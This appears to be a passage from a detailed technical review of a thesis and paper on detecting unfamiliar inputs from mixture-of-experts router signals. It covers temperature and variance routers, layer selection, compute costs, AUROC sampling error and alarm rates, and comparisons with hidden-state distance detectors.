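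That is surprisingly high for a router that chooses experts at random, because two independent draws at a moderate temperature would often differ even without noise. The toy router in the table above misses its top two experts 14% of the time at T = 0.5, and drawing eight experts out of forty makes disagreement much more likely. The temperatures could therefore be very low, or Li and Wicker may have used the same random numbers for the clean and noisy inputs or skipped the random draw in this test.

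The calibration results are evidence against a complete return to ordinary routing. On OpenBookQA, Granite's expected calibration error was 0.252 with the ordinary router and 0.052 with the temperature router. The two errors would have been equal if both routers had picked the same experts with the same weights.

But the temperature can change the output without changing the selected experts. In Li and Wicker's published code, the scaled logits also determine the weights on those experts. If the toy router keeps experts 1 and 2, expert 1 gets a weight of 0.62 at T = 2, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. A very low temperature would give nearly all the weight to one expert. The better calibration could therefore come from random selection, from the changed weights or from both.

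*DirMoE* (Vahidi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues) argues that the usual top-K softmax mixes up which experts to activate with how much each should contribute. The temperature router has the same problem because one number controls both. If the network needs concentrated weights to answer well, its selection also becomes less random. Using T only for the draw and computing the weights from the original logits would separate the two effects, but neither the thesis nor the paper tests this.

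#### No default for unfamiliar tokens

The temperature network also lacks the high default that may help the predicted-variance router, whose added layers have no biases. The published temperature network has biases, so a token that activates no hidden units gets a temperature of log(1 + exp(b)), where b is the output layer's bias. If b starts near zero, this temperature starts near 0.69 and then changes during training on OpenBookQA. If training lowers the temperature mainly by lowering b, it lowers the temperature of unfamiliar tokens as well as familiar ones.

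This could explain why one network's output rises on medical questions and the other's does not, but it is a conjecture. One could test it by removing the biases and fixing a high default temperature, for example T = log(1 + exp(a + 2)), which is 2.13 when a = 0. The network would then have to learn specific features of familiar tokens to lower their temperature.

### Two versions of the training formula

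The paper gives two formulas for training the temperature network, and the difference between them could matter. Both use Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and keeping the K experts with the largest sums is equivalent to drawing K experts without replacement from the softmax probabilities.

Li and Wicker's pseudocode adds the noise before dividing by the temperature, while their code listing divides first:

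pseudocode: (l + g) / T

code listing: l / T + g

In the pseudocode, the temperature does not affect which experts the router picks during training. Dividing all the sums by the same positive number does not change their order, so the draw always follows the probabilities at T = 1. In the code listing, the temperature does affect the ranking, because it changes the size of the logits relative to the noise.

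Suppose two experts have logits of 2 and 1, and their noise values are 0.1 and 0.9. The pseudocode compares 2.1/T with 1.9/T, so the first expert wins at every temperature. The code listing compares 2.1 with 1.9 at T = 1, so the first expert wins, but at T = 2 it compares 1.1 with 1.4, so the second expert wins.

When the trained router is in use, T determines how randomly it selects experts. Under the pseudocode, T changes only the weights on the selected experts during training. The network would therefore learn which temperature gives good weights, but it would get no training signal about when random selection is safe.

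#### The printed code

The code listing matches the router's behaviour in use more closely, but it has other problems if the full training code works as printed. It produces a vector with a 1 for one expert and 0 for all the others, then takes the K largest entries. On Granite, the noisy logits therefore determine only one of the eight selected experts. The software's tie-breaking rule picks the other seven from the 39 experts tied at zero, regardless of their logits.

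Such a selection would strongly favor a lower temperature during training. Suppose the properly drawn expert has a logit of 2 and the seven others each have a logit of −1. If the layer rescales the weights to sum to one, the drawn expert gets a weight of 0.74 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. Lowering T nearly removes the seven arbitrary experts from the output, which should usually reduce the task loss. The resulting collapse would come from how the code selects experts in training rather than from a general conflict between accuracy and randomness.

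The listing also passes on only the positions of the selected experts, and no gradient can flow through positions, so the task loss can adjust T only through the weights. Even though T affects the selection, the gradient contains no information about whether a different selection would have been better.

These points follow from the formulas and the listing, but their connection to the poor detection scores is conjecture. The listing leaves out parts of the router for clarity, and the code that produced the results may differ from it. Training the same network with each formula and comparing the temperatures would show how much the choice matters.

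Other methods let the gradient account for the selection. *ProbMoE* draws a set of K experts and computes gradients through each expert's exact marginal probability, which is its chance of being in the set. In the toy router, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of drawing experts 1 and 2 together from 63% to 40%, so the marginal probabilities change too. A temperature network trained this way would get a signal about how T affects selection. However, *ProbMoE* is a method for training routers, and its results don't show whether such a temperature would detect unfamiliar inputs.

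### Why the rescaled entropy may succeed

A temperature that cannot separate the questions on its own might still improve the entropy, for two reasons. Its variation from token to token might be useful only when combined with the logits, or its typical value might be a better setting than T = 1.

#### Temperature and logits in combination

Li and Wicker favour the combination explanation. They write that the temperature "modulates" the entropy and amplifies the uncertainty of ambiguous inputs in a way the ordinary router cannot.

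This is possible even when the temperature has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. For example, in a router with two experts, the entropy depends only on the gap between their logits divided by T, and it rises as this ratio falls.

| Token | Gap between logits | T | Gap divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Familiar 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

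Both groups have temperatures of 0.5 and 1, so T alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. The entropy without rescaling gives 0.875, because one unfamiliar token ties with a familiar one. After division by T, the entropy separates the groups perfectly. The combination works like this only if the network sets T higher for an unfamiliar token than for a familiar token with similar logits.

The example shows that the explanation is coherent, but the published scores do not test it. The rescaled entropy would also have a high AUROC if T were the same for every token and its value happened to suit the task.

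#### The effect of a constant temperature

Dividing all logits by the same constant can change the ranking of tokens by entropy. Suppose a router has eight experts. Token A has two logits of 2 and six of −2, and token B has one logit of 2 and seven of 0.5.

| Token | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 2 and six of −2 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| B: 2 and seven of 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.12 |

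At T = 1, token B has the higher entropy because its seven weaker experts together hold 61% of the probability. At T = 0.25, those seven hold less than 2%, and B's entropy falls close to zero. Token A still has a tie between two experts, so its entropy stays close to log 2, or 0.69. Token A has the higher entropy below a temperature of about 0.4.

As T approaches zero, the entropy depends only on how many experts tie for the highest logit, whereas ordinary gate entropy, at T = 1, depends on all the logits. A low temperature would help detection if unfamiliar questions tended to give the top few experts similar logits and the many weak experts contributed mostly noise to the entropy at T = 1.

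At a high temperature, the entropy is approximately

H ≈ log N − v / (2T²)

where v is the plain variance of the logits across the experts. The ranking then depends on how widely all the logits are spread, with every expert counting equally. That would help if unfamiliar tokens had logits closer together overall. Neither case can overcome the softmax's other limitation, since adding the same number to every logit still has no effect at any temperature.

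In an image-classification experiment on Fashion-MNIST by Alemi and colleagues, dividing the output logits by 100 raised the AUROC of the entropy on handwritten digits by 0.157, about as much as the gain of 0.155 for Granite's router on MedMCQA. A gain of this size therefore does not require a temperature that varies between inputs. The result does not show which temperature would suit a router, because the high constant was applied to a classifier's output logits.

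The collapse described in the thesis is consistent with the constant-temperature explanation. If the network predicts nearly the same temperature for every token, T cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar questions, but it can still change how the entropy ranks them. Each of the ten modified layers has its own temperature network, so each could converge to a different constant, which would change how much each layer contributes to the average entropy. Layers with higher temperatures can dominate that average because layers with very low temperatures have little entropy to contribute.

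DeepSeek-MoE's temperature T is not strictly constant and rises on medical and legal questions. Part of the model's gain could come from T raising the entropy on those questions. On Granite, where T has no clear relation to the subject, the gain on MedMCQA is just as large (0.155 against 0.154), so this effect cannot be the main cause there.

#### The missing control

One could separate the two explanations by replacing T(u) in each modified layer with that layer's average temperature over the OpenBookQA questions, then recomputing the entropy and its AUROC from the same logits. If Granite's AUROC on MedMCQA stays near 0.83, the differences in temperature between tokens add nothing. If it falls back to about 0.68, they are essential. Shuffling the temperatures at random between questions would be a second check, because it keeps their full range but breaks their connection to the logits.

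Li and Wicker report neither test. They trained a router with a fixed temperature but tested only its calibration. On OpenBookQA, it reduced Granite's expected calibration error to 0.107, about twice the error with the learned temperature. The learned temperature had the lower error in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. The exception was Granite on MedMCQA, where the error was 0.053 with the learned temperature and 0.039 with the fixed one.

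These results favour learning the temperature, but they do not show that it needs to vary between tokens. The fixed-temperature router used a single global value, whereas the learned version could have a different value in each layer. An earlier experiment with Granite, in which Li and Wicker sampled experts at a fixed temperature in one layer at a time, suggests that this difference matters. Sampling in the first two layers reduced accuracy considerably, while a temperature of 0.3 in middle and later layers consistently improved calibration and maintained accuracy. Ten well-chosen constants, one per layer, might therefore provide most of the benefit of the ten networks that predict temperature.

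The outcome would also determine whether the temperature network is worth training as a detector. If constant temperatures are enough, one could compute the entropy from an ordinary router's logits, using a temperature chosen for each layer on a validation set, without any new network or random selection.

### Learned temperatures in other models

Learning a temperature or a similar scale has worked better in models where the training data provide a correct answer for the quantity being scaled. Li's penalty was inspired by Kendall and Gal's 2017 work on uncertainty in computer vision, which illustrates the difference. Their regression network predicts a value and a variance σ², and its loss for an error of r is

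r² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The variance that minimizes the loss is σ² = r², so the network learns to predict a high variance where errors are large. The logarithm stops the variance from growing without limit. In the temperature router, the logarithm has the opposite sign, so it favors higher temperatures, and the task loss has to limit them. No term compares the router's choice with a correct choice of experts.

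A temperature on a classifier's output also has a clear target. If the classifier has logits z and the correct class is y, the derivative of the usual loss with respect to T is

(z_y − Σ p_j z_j) / T²

Raising T reduces the loss when the correct class has a lower logit than the probability-weighted average. Suppose the logits are 2 and 0 and T = 1, which gives an average of 1.76. If the second class is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to T is −1.76, and training raises the temperature. If the first is correct, the derivative is 0.24, and training lowers the temperature slightly. Training therefore produces high temperatures for inputs on which the classifier tends to be confidently wrong.

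*Generalized ODIN* (2020), by Hsu and colleagues, uses this kind of training to detect unfamiliar images. It writes each class score as a fraction whose numerator depends on the class and whose denominator depends only on the image, so the denominator acts as a learned temperature. The classifier trains on ordinary class labels and needs no unfamiliar images. *Temperature as Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, needs no class labels. Its network learns to match two altered copies of the same image among many other images, with the matching copy serving as the correct answer. It also predicts a temperature for each image, which the paper reports helps detect OOD images.

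Both methods still depend on extrapolation, because an image that is hard to classify or match is not necessarily unfamiliar. But their training at least penalises a low temperature when the scores are wrong. Running several sets of experts on some training tokens, and recording which set led to the best answer, could give the temperature router a similar signal. The network could then learn to predict a high temperature where the router's logits ranked the sets badly. Training would take more compute, and nothing in the thesis or the paper shows whether this would work on unfamiliar subjects.

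## Which layers to read, and what the signals cost

Li and Wicker averaged each signal over ten of Granite's 32 MoE layers, which they chose with a noise test.

### The noise test

The test uses Granite after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and disturbs one layer at a time, so that errors from earlier layers don't build up:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of each token's vector, just before the layer's attention step.
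2. Let the router select eight experts for the clean vector and eight for the noisy one.
3. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets (experts in both divided by experts in either).

The standard deviation of the noise is γ times the average length of the token vectors, with γ between 0.001 and 0.05. At γ = 0.01, Li found instability concentrated in layers 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31.

Those ranges contain twelve layers, and neither the thesis nor the paper lists the ten that were modified. Li advises against random routing in the earliest layers because it lowered accuracy there. Leaving out layers 0 and 1 gives ten, so the modified layers were probably those in the other three groups. The paper shows per-layer results only for Granite and does not name the layers chosen in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE.

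The formula makes the noise quite large, although Li calls it minimal. A noise vector with 1,536 coordinates is typically √1536, or about 39, times as long as the standard deviation of each coordinate. At γ = 0.01, the noise is therefore about 39% as long as an average token vector. It is about 4% as long at γ = 0.001 and nearly twice as long at γ = 0.05.

In the modified layers, the ordinary router had an average similarity of 0.946 at γ = 0.001, 0.650 at 0.005 and 0.422 at 0.01. A similarity of 0.422 means about 4.7 shared experts out of eight, while two random sets would share 1.6 on average. *L2R* (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 directly to the inputs of an ordinary linear router and found an overlap of 0.968 between sets of eight experts. If those inputs have coordinates of typical size 1, the noise was about 2% of their length, which fits Granite's similarity of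 0.946 with 4% noise. Granite's low scores may therefore be due more to the size of the noise than to the router.

Much smaller disturbances can still change the selection. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared a model's routing in its training software and its text-generation software. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that routing in a 24-layer model differed in an average of 3.69 layers per token and matched in every layer for only 8.0% of tokens. If the layers disagreed independently, at most 2% of tokens would match in every layer. Disagreements therefore cluster on certain tokens, so instability depends on the token as well as the layer.

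The selection changes when noise reverses the order of the last expert selected and the first one left out. In the toy router that selects two of four experts, the logits of these two experts differ by 1 for the token with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and by 0.1 for the token with logits 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each logit swaps experts 2 and 3 about 0.02% of the time for the first token and 36% of the time for the second.

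A small gap may also mean that the choice of expert hardly matters. In a 40-layer model, *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found that the gap between the two highest routing weights fell from about 0.024 near layer 20 to 0.006 at layer 37, and it suggests that experts in the late layers may be similar enough to replace one another. The noise test alone is therefore not a strong reason to expect unstable layers to detect unfamiliar inputs well.

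### The placement test

Li and Wicker tested this choice by modifying different sets of ten layers in Granite. The table shows the AUROC for separating OpenBookQA questions from the law questions in MMLU.

| Signal | Layers 0–9 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 22–31 | Ten least stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | 0.638 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| Predicted variance, full covariance | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.834 |
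| Entropy after division by T | 0.703 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.824 |

The paper labels the last row only as the temperature router, but that row's score of 0.824 matches the rescaled entropy, not the raw temperature.

All three signals score higher when read from the last ten layers than from the first ten, and highest when read from the ten least stable layers. The difference between the least stable layers and the last ten is 0.090 for dropout variance, well beyond the sampling error. It is 0.042 for predicted variance, about twice the standard error, and 0.017 for rescaled entropy, which is within the sampling error.

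Li and Wicker trained new router parts in each set of layers and then read the signal from those same layers, so the test changes two things at once. The first ten layers may score poorly because their signals contain little information about the subject, or because modifying them damages the model. There is some evidence of damage, since dropout in those layers gave an expected calibration error of 0.302 on OpenBookQA, worse than the ordinary router's 0.252.

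One could distinguish the two explanations by reading gate entropy from all 32 layers of the same ordinary model. If the least stable layers still gave the highest AUROC, they would be better layers to read. The formula for dropout variance allows the same test without new training.

In another layer test, Li measured detection with output entropy, which is always read at the end of the model, so the reading point stayed fixed. With full covariance, the AUROC was 0.783 when Li modified only the last layer, 0.811 with the last five layers and 0.853 with the least stable layers. This shows that the choice of layers to modify affects the trained model, but the number of layers also changed between these runs.

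Unlike the other sets, the least stable layers are also spread across the model. Neighbouring layers probably give similar signals, so averaging them removes little noise. Suppose that ten layers each have an AUROC of 0.70, with normally distributed signals of equal variance. Averaging the signals gives an AUROC of 0.71 if the correlation between each pair is 0.9, and 0.76 if it is 0.5. Ten evenly spaced layers would be a useful control, but neither document includes one.

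Li and Wicker chose ten layers after trying one to fifteen with the full-covariance router. Calibration improved steadily up to ten layers and only slightly after that. They did not report how the number of layers affects detection.

The best layers in Granite may not be the best in other models. Li warns that some MoE models show no large differences in stability between layers, so the noise test gives little guidance for them. Other routing measures also change across layers in ways that depend on the model. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gate entropy falls with depth along quite different curves in different models. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, the evenness of expert usage varies much more from layer to layer in Nemotron, which mixes MoE layers with other kinds of layer, than in Qwen3.

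### What the average over layers can hide

A plain average gives the most influence to the layers whose signals vary most, whether or not they separate the questions. Suppose one layer separates two familiar questions from two unfamiliar ones perfectly, while the other layer varies more but carries no information:

| Question | Layer A | Layer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
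| Familiar 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Unfamiliar 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Unfamiliar 2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.15 |

Layer A has an AUROC of 1, but the average has only 0.75. If we first subtract each layer's mean over the familiar questions and divide by its standard deviation, the average also has an AUROC of 1 in this example. For this reason, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), which uses routing to judge steps of reasoning, rescales each layer's signal before averaging. Li and Wicker don't describe any such rescaling.

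Averaging also assumes the same layers suit every input. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) tested this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a detector that chose up to nine layers for each image wrongly accepted 18.9% of unfamiliar ones. With the best fixed set of layers, that rate levelled off at about 33.5%. CLIP's layers are not MoE routers, so the size of the gain may differ for routers.

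Early routers can contain more information than the placement test suggests. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the routing probabilities of a vision-language model to detect questions about objects missing from an image. A classifier using only layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.999 for all 48 layers. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) used routing patterns to choose between a model's answers, and the first tenth of the layers worked nearly as well as the whole network. Both methods use the weights on particular experts, but entropy and total variance discard the experts' identities. An early layer could therefore be informative even if its entropy or total variance detects shift poorly.

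### What the final token can hide

Li and Wicker read every signal at the final token, so they may miss information from the rest of the question that attention does not carry to that token. Studies of other detectors disagree about how much this matters.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal vectors to recognise high-stakes conversations. On a dataset unlike the training data, the two classifiers that used only the last token scored about 0.69, while one that averaged over all tokens scored 0.774. By contrast, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that the last token worked best for measuring how far a safety classifier's internal vectors lay from familiar ones. The paper attributes this partly to the classifier being trained to output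 its classification at that token. Fine-tuning on answer letters similarly trains Granite to produce its answer at the final token, so that token is a reasonable place to read for multiple-choice questions, though it may be a poor one for long conversations.

Averaging over tokens also loses information, because a text whose two tokens score 0 and 1 has the same average as one whose tokens both score 0.5. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses a similar example to show how an average can hide an unfamiliar text, and it learns how to combine the tokens instead of averaging them.

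The final token may also make it harder to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, since a hard question makes the model's prediction uncertain at that point. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the experts that routers selected with sampled alternatives for the same token. The selections were good on tokens the model predicted confidently, but on hard tokens they were rarely among the expert sets with the lowest loss. This pattern held across layers and models.

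Question length could also matter. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (2025) found that a classifier about as simple as a router could predict whether a token was in the first or second half of a sequence, so the token's vector carries information about position to the router. Law questions in MMLU are often long case descriptions, while many OpenBookQA questions are a single sentence, so a signal that followed length could separate the two datasets. Length is a less likely explanation for the high scores on MedMCQA, where many questions are short. Comparing only questions of similar length would show whether length explains the separation.

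### Computing and memory costs

These are the costs of modifying ten layers of Granite, as a share of the computation and the active parameters for each token:

| Router | Extra computation | Extra parameters | Share of active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 35 samples | 2.32% | none | 0% |
| Predicted variance, independent logits | 0.77% | 6.2 million | 0.78% |
| Predicted variance, full covariance | 1.07% | 9.2 million | 1.15% |
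| Temperature | 0.67% | 5.9 million | 0.74% |

Gate entropy with the ordinary router needs no new parameters and almost no extra computation, since the router already produces the probabilities. The full-covariance router adds slightly more computation than the "less than 1%" stated in the paper's abstract. Both documents count operations and give no running times for the routers.

The figure of zero extra parameters for dropout comes from the thesis. The paper instead gives 20.9 million, or 2.61%, on the assumption that running all the samples at once requires 34 extra copies of each router's weights. But dropout here changes the token's vector, so one weight matrix can process all 35 versions of the vector, though they still take up some temporary memory.

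Most of the computation for dropout comes from repeating the router's matrix multiplication. The extra samples take 20.9 million operations per token over ten layers, while the exact formula for the variance takes about 0.03 million. Skipping the samples saves much less for full covariance, because the added network still has to compute L, which accounts for about 1.01 of the 1.07 percentage points.

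Creating the signal takes more compute than reading it. For the dropout, predicted-variance and temperature routers, Li and Wicker searched for good settings, then ran the second stage of training for up to ten epochs, which usually took one to three hours per dataset on A100 GPUs. Gate entropy doesn't need this stage, although their scores for it come from a model already fine-tuned on OpenBookQA.

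The second stage can also make the model less accurate. On OpenBookQA, Granite's accuracy hardly changed, from 74.6% with the ordinary router to 74.0% with full covariance. When Li and Wicker trained and tested on MedMCQA, it fell from 55.0% to 49.4% with full covariance or dropout, and to 47.6% with the temperature router. Letting the ordinary router select the experts and running the trained network only at the final token, as a monitor, might avoid this loss. It would also reduce the computation to about 1% of that needed to process one token per question. But the signal might change, because the later layers would receive different vectors from those in training. Neither document tests this arrangement.

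## How the router signals compare with each other and with the rest of the model

In all three models that Li and Wicker tested, the best router signals are the predicted variance with full covariance and the entropy rescaled by the predicted temperature. The predicted temperature alone is the worst signal. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets of unfamiliar questions, using the paper's scores for the rescaled entropy rather than the lower ones in the thesis.

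| Signal | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance, full covariance | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.733 |
| Entropy after division by T | 0.743 | 0.773 | 0.729 |
| Predicted variance, independent logits | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.723 |
| Dropout variance | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| Gate entropy, ordinary router | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.637 |
| Predicted temperature | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.559 |

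The top two signals differ by at most 0.006. The rescaled entropy has the higher average AUPRC in every model, by about 0.02 (0.728 against 0.707 on Granite), so their order depends on the measure.

The paper's abstract reports a 12% improvement in AUROC, which does not match this table. The best signal scores 0.096 or 0.097 higher than the ordinary router's gate entropy, a gain of 14% to 15%. Li and Wicker do not explain the 12%. Two other gains on Granite are about 12%, though either match could be a coincidence. On ARC-Challenge, the full-covariance variance scores 0.709, against 0.633 for ordinary gate entropy, and on MedMCQA, output entropy rises from 0.762 to 0.853. A percentage of the full AUROC is also a poor measure of the gain, because guessing already scores 0.5. On Granite, the margin over guessing grows from 0.152 to 0.249, an increase of 64%.

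### What the router adds to the model's output

Output entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, needs no access to the router, so it is the obvious signal for a router to beat. The paper's conclusion calls the router's variance a "distinct and superior signal" compared with predictive entropy, but its detection tables include only gate entropy. Li did measure output entropy in the thesis, for Granite. These are the average AUROC scores for each version of the model, next to those of its best router signal:

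| Router in the model | Output entropy | Best router signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.711 | 0.652 (gate entropy) |
| Dropout | 0.726 | 0.717 (logit variance) |
| Predicted variance, independent logits | 0.743 | 0.737 (logit variance) |
| Predicted variance, full covariance | 0.756 | 0.749 (logit variance) |
| Temperature | 0.728 | 0.743 (rescaled entropy) |

In an unmodified model, output entropy clearly beats gate entropy, by 0.059. Within the same modified model, output entropy scores slightly higher than logit variance for all three routers that produce a logit variance. Only the temperature router has a signal that scores higher than its own model's output entropy. The thesis concludes that the new router signals beat final-layer entropy "decisively", but this holds at most against the output entropy of the unmodified model (0.749 against 0.711).

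Much of the benefit of the full-covariance router therefore shows up in the output and can be measured without looking at the router. Li attributes this to uncertainty that spreads from the router through the rest of the network. Simpler explanations are possible. The added network also shifts the mean of the logits, and training that shift without any noise would show how much the noise matters. Dividing the ordinary model's output logits by a constant might also help, as it did for the image classifier of Alemi and colleagues. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports these controls.

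#### Combining the signals

Two signals with the same AUROC could detect the same questions or different ones. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.85, with normally distributed scores of equal variance. Adding the two scores gives an AUROC of 0.93 if they are uncorrelated within each group of questions, 0.88 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.86 if it is 0.9. The correlation between logit variance and output entropy would therefore show whether reading the router improves detection enough to be useful, but neither document reports it or tests a combined signal.

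Researchers have combined router signals with other signals in other models. Lee and colleagues added gate entropy to output entropy in their driving model, which helped on four of the five kinds of unfamiliar image. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* combined the concentration of the router's probabilities with disagreement between experts and got an AUROC of 0.668 in a single pass, against about 0.640 for several methods that used one signal. The gain is small, and the experts in that model are adapter modules.

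A stricter test is whether a routing signal still helps once the model's confidence is known. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) applied this test to a different design, in which the routing weights mix internal representations instead of choosing experts. It compared the model's accuracy between groups with the same confidence but different routing entropy, then repeated the comparison with other training seeds. No apparent effect of routing replicated across the 24 replicated runs. The paper also warns that its tests could miss an effect, and it studied errors rather than distribution shift, so it doesn't settle whether MoE router signals help detect shift once confidence is known. The same method would work for that question, by checking whether logit variance still separates OpenBookQA from medical questions when output entropy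 is similar.

### Sampling error

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates how much an AUROC, A, would vary if one drew new questions. With n questions on each side, the standard error SE is given by

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one in-distribution input. Q₂ estimates the chance that one OOD input scores higher than two in-distribution inputs.

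The full-covariance variance has an AUROC of 0.844 on MedMCQA for Granite. With 500 questions on each side, Q₁ is 0.730 and Q₂ is 0.773, which gives a standard error of 0.013. The ordinary router's gate entropy has an AUROC of 0.612 on ARC-Easy, with a standard error of 0.018. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.82 to 0.87 for the first AUROC and 0.58 to 0.65 for the second.

The averages in the first table are more precise, with a standard error of roughly 0.011 for averages near 0.75 and 0.013 for those near 0.65. They use four times as many OOD questions, but all four comparisons share the same 500 OpenBookQA questions, so the standard error falls by less than half.

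#### Why a paired test would be sharper

These errors overstate the uncertainty about which of two signals is better. Both signals score the same 1,000 questions, so if the sample happens to contain many odd OpenBookQA questions, both AUROCs probably fall and the gap between them changes less. If the two scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and r is the correlation between them over repeated samples, the variance of their difference is

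s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

On MedMCQA, the full-covariance variance beats dropout variance by 0.058 on Granite. The standard error of that difference is 0.019 if r is zero and 0.009 if r is 0.8.

Finding r requires every question's score, which neither document includes. With those scores, one could run a paired bootstrap, which draws 500 questions from each side with replacement, computes both AUROCs on that draw, records the difference and repeats. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used 1,000 such paired draws to measure how a change to the data affected a detector's AUROC.

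#### Which rankings survive

The rescaled entropy, dropout variance and both kinds of predicted variance all beat the ordinary router's gate entropy, which beats the raw temperature. Even the unpaired standard errors are small enough to settle this coarse ranking. The full-covariance variance leads dropout variance by 0.031 to 0.033, about two unpaired standard errors, so that ranking is likely but less certain.

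The data don't support finer rankings among the full-covariance variance, the rescaled entropy and the output entropy of the full-covariance model. Full covariance leads independent logits by 0.010 to 0.017, and a paired test might confirm that lead.

All these figures cover only the variation from the choice of questions. Retraining the same router with a different random seed could also change its scores. The paper describes its calibration results as averages over five runs, but the thesis, which has the same figures for Granite, describes the runs as five stochastic forward passes. Even the calibration results may therefore not include any variation from retraining.

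### What a score means for an alarm

To turn a signal into an alarm, one has to choose a threshold. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have normally distributed scores with equal variance, the AUROC fixes the distance d between their means, in standard deviations:

A = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.844 gives d = 1.43. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs is 1.64 standard deviations above their mean and 0.21 above the mean of unfamiliar inputs, so it catches 41% of the unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of 0.652 gives d = 0.55, and a threshold with the same false alarm rate catches 14%.

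In use, unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 inputs:

| | AUROC 0.844 | AUROC 0.652 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught, out of 100 | 41 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 familiar inputs | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 3% |

With the better signal, about eleven of every twelve alarms are still false. This is due as much to the false alarm rate as to the signal, because even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs would be right in only 17% of its alarms at the same false alarm rate. Lowering that rate to 1% makes 16% of the better signal's alarms correct, but the signal then catches less than a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs. In a balanced test like that of Li and Wicker, 89% of the better signal's alarms would be correct at the 5% threshold.

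A signal like this could still help choose which inputs to send to a person or a slower model, since an input it flags is about eight times as likely as average to be unfamiliar, but it would be a poor reason to refuse an answer.

The catch rate implied by an AUROC depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance. If the scores of unfamiliar inputs have half the standard deviation of those of familiar inputs, an AUROC of 0.844 corresponds to a catch rate of 15% at a 5% false alarm rate. If they have one and a half times the standard deviation, the catch rate is 55%. Li and Wicker could remove this guesswork by reporting the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate, computed from the scores they already have.

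### Detectors that measure distances between hidden states

Many detectors ignore the router and measure how far a hidden state, one of the model's internal vectors, lies from those of familiar inputs. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the familiar ones. Suppose the familiar vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1. The vector (2, 0) has a squared distance of 1, while (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4, because familiar vectors vary less along the second coordinate. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest stored familiar vectors. Both methods can detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary coordinates, which dropout variance misses.

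*AP-OOD* compared its learned weighting of tokens with other detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large mixed collection of text called the Pile. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, uses only the model's output.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.991 |
| Perplexity | 0.776 | 0.483 | 0.992 |
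| Mahalanobis distance | 0.678 | 0.353 | 0.979 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.653 | 0.393 | 0.815 |

The scores vary far more between the five sets of unfamiliar text than between most of the methods. Nearly all the methods do best on Twitter posts. On posts from the forum 4chan, both simple distances score well below 0.5, so they rank these posts as more familiar than the training data.

The 4chan results also show why AUROC alone can mislead. *AP-OOD*'s method has a higher AUROC there than perplexity (0.880 against 0.651), but a worse false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (88% against 73%).

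None of these scores can be ranked against the router's, because the data and tasks differ. Pythia's unfamiliar texts came from outside the collection that *AP-OOD* treats as Pythia's training data, whereas Granite had very likely seen medical and legal text before fine-tuning. The detectors also scored running text, while the router signals come from the last token of a multiple-choice question. According to the full title of Ray's paper, a Mahalanobis distance over several layers works best in image classification, but that is also a different task.

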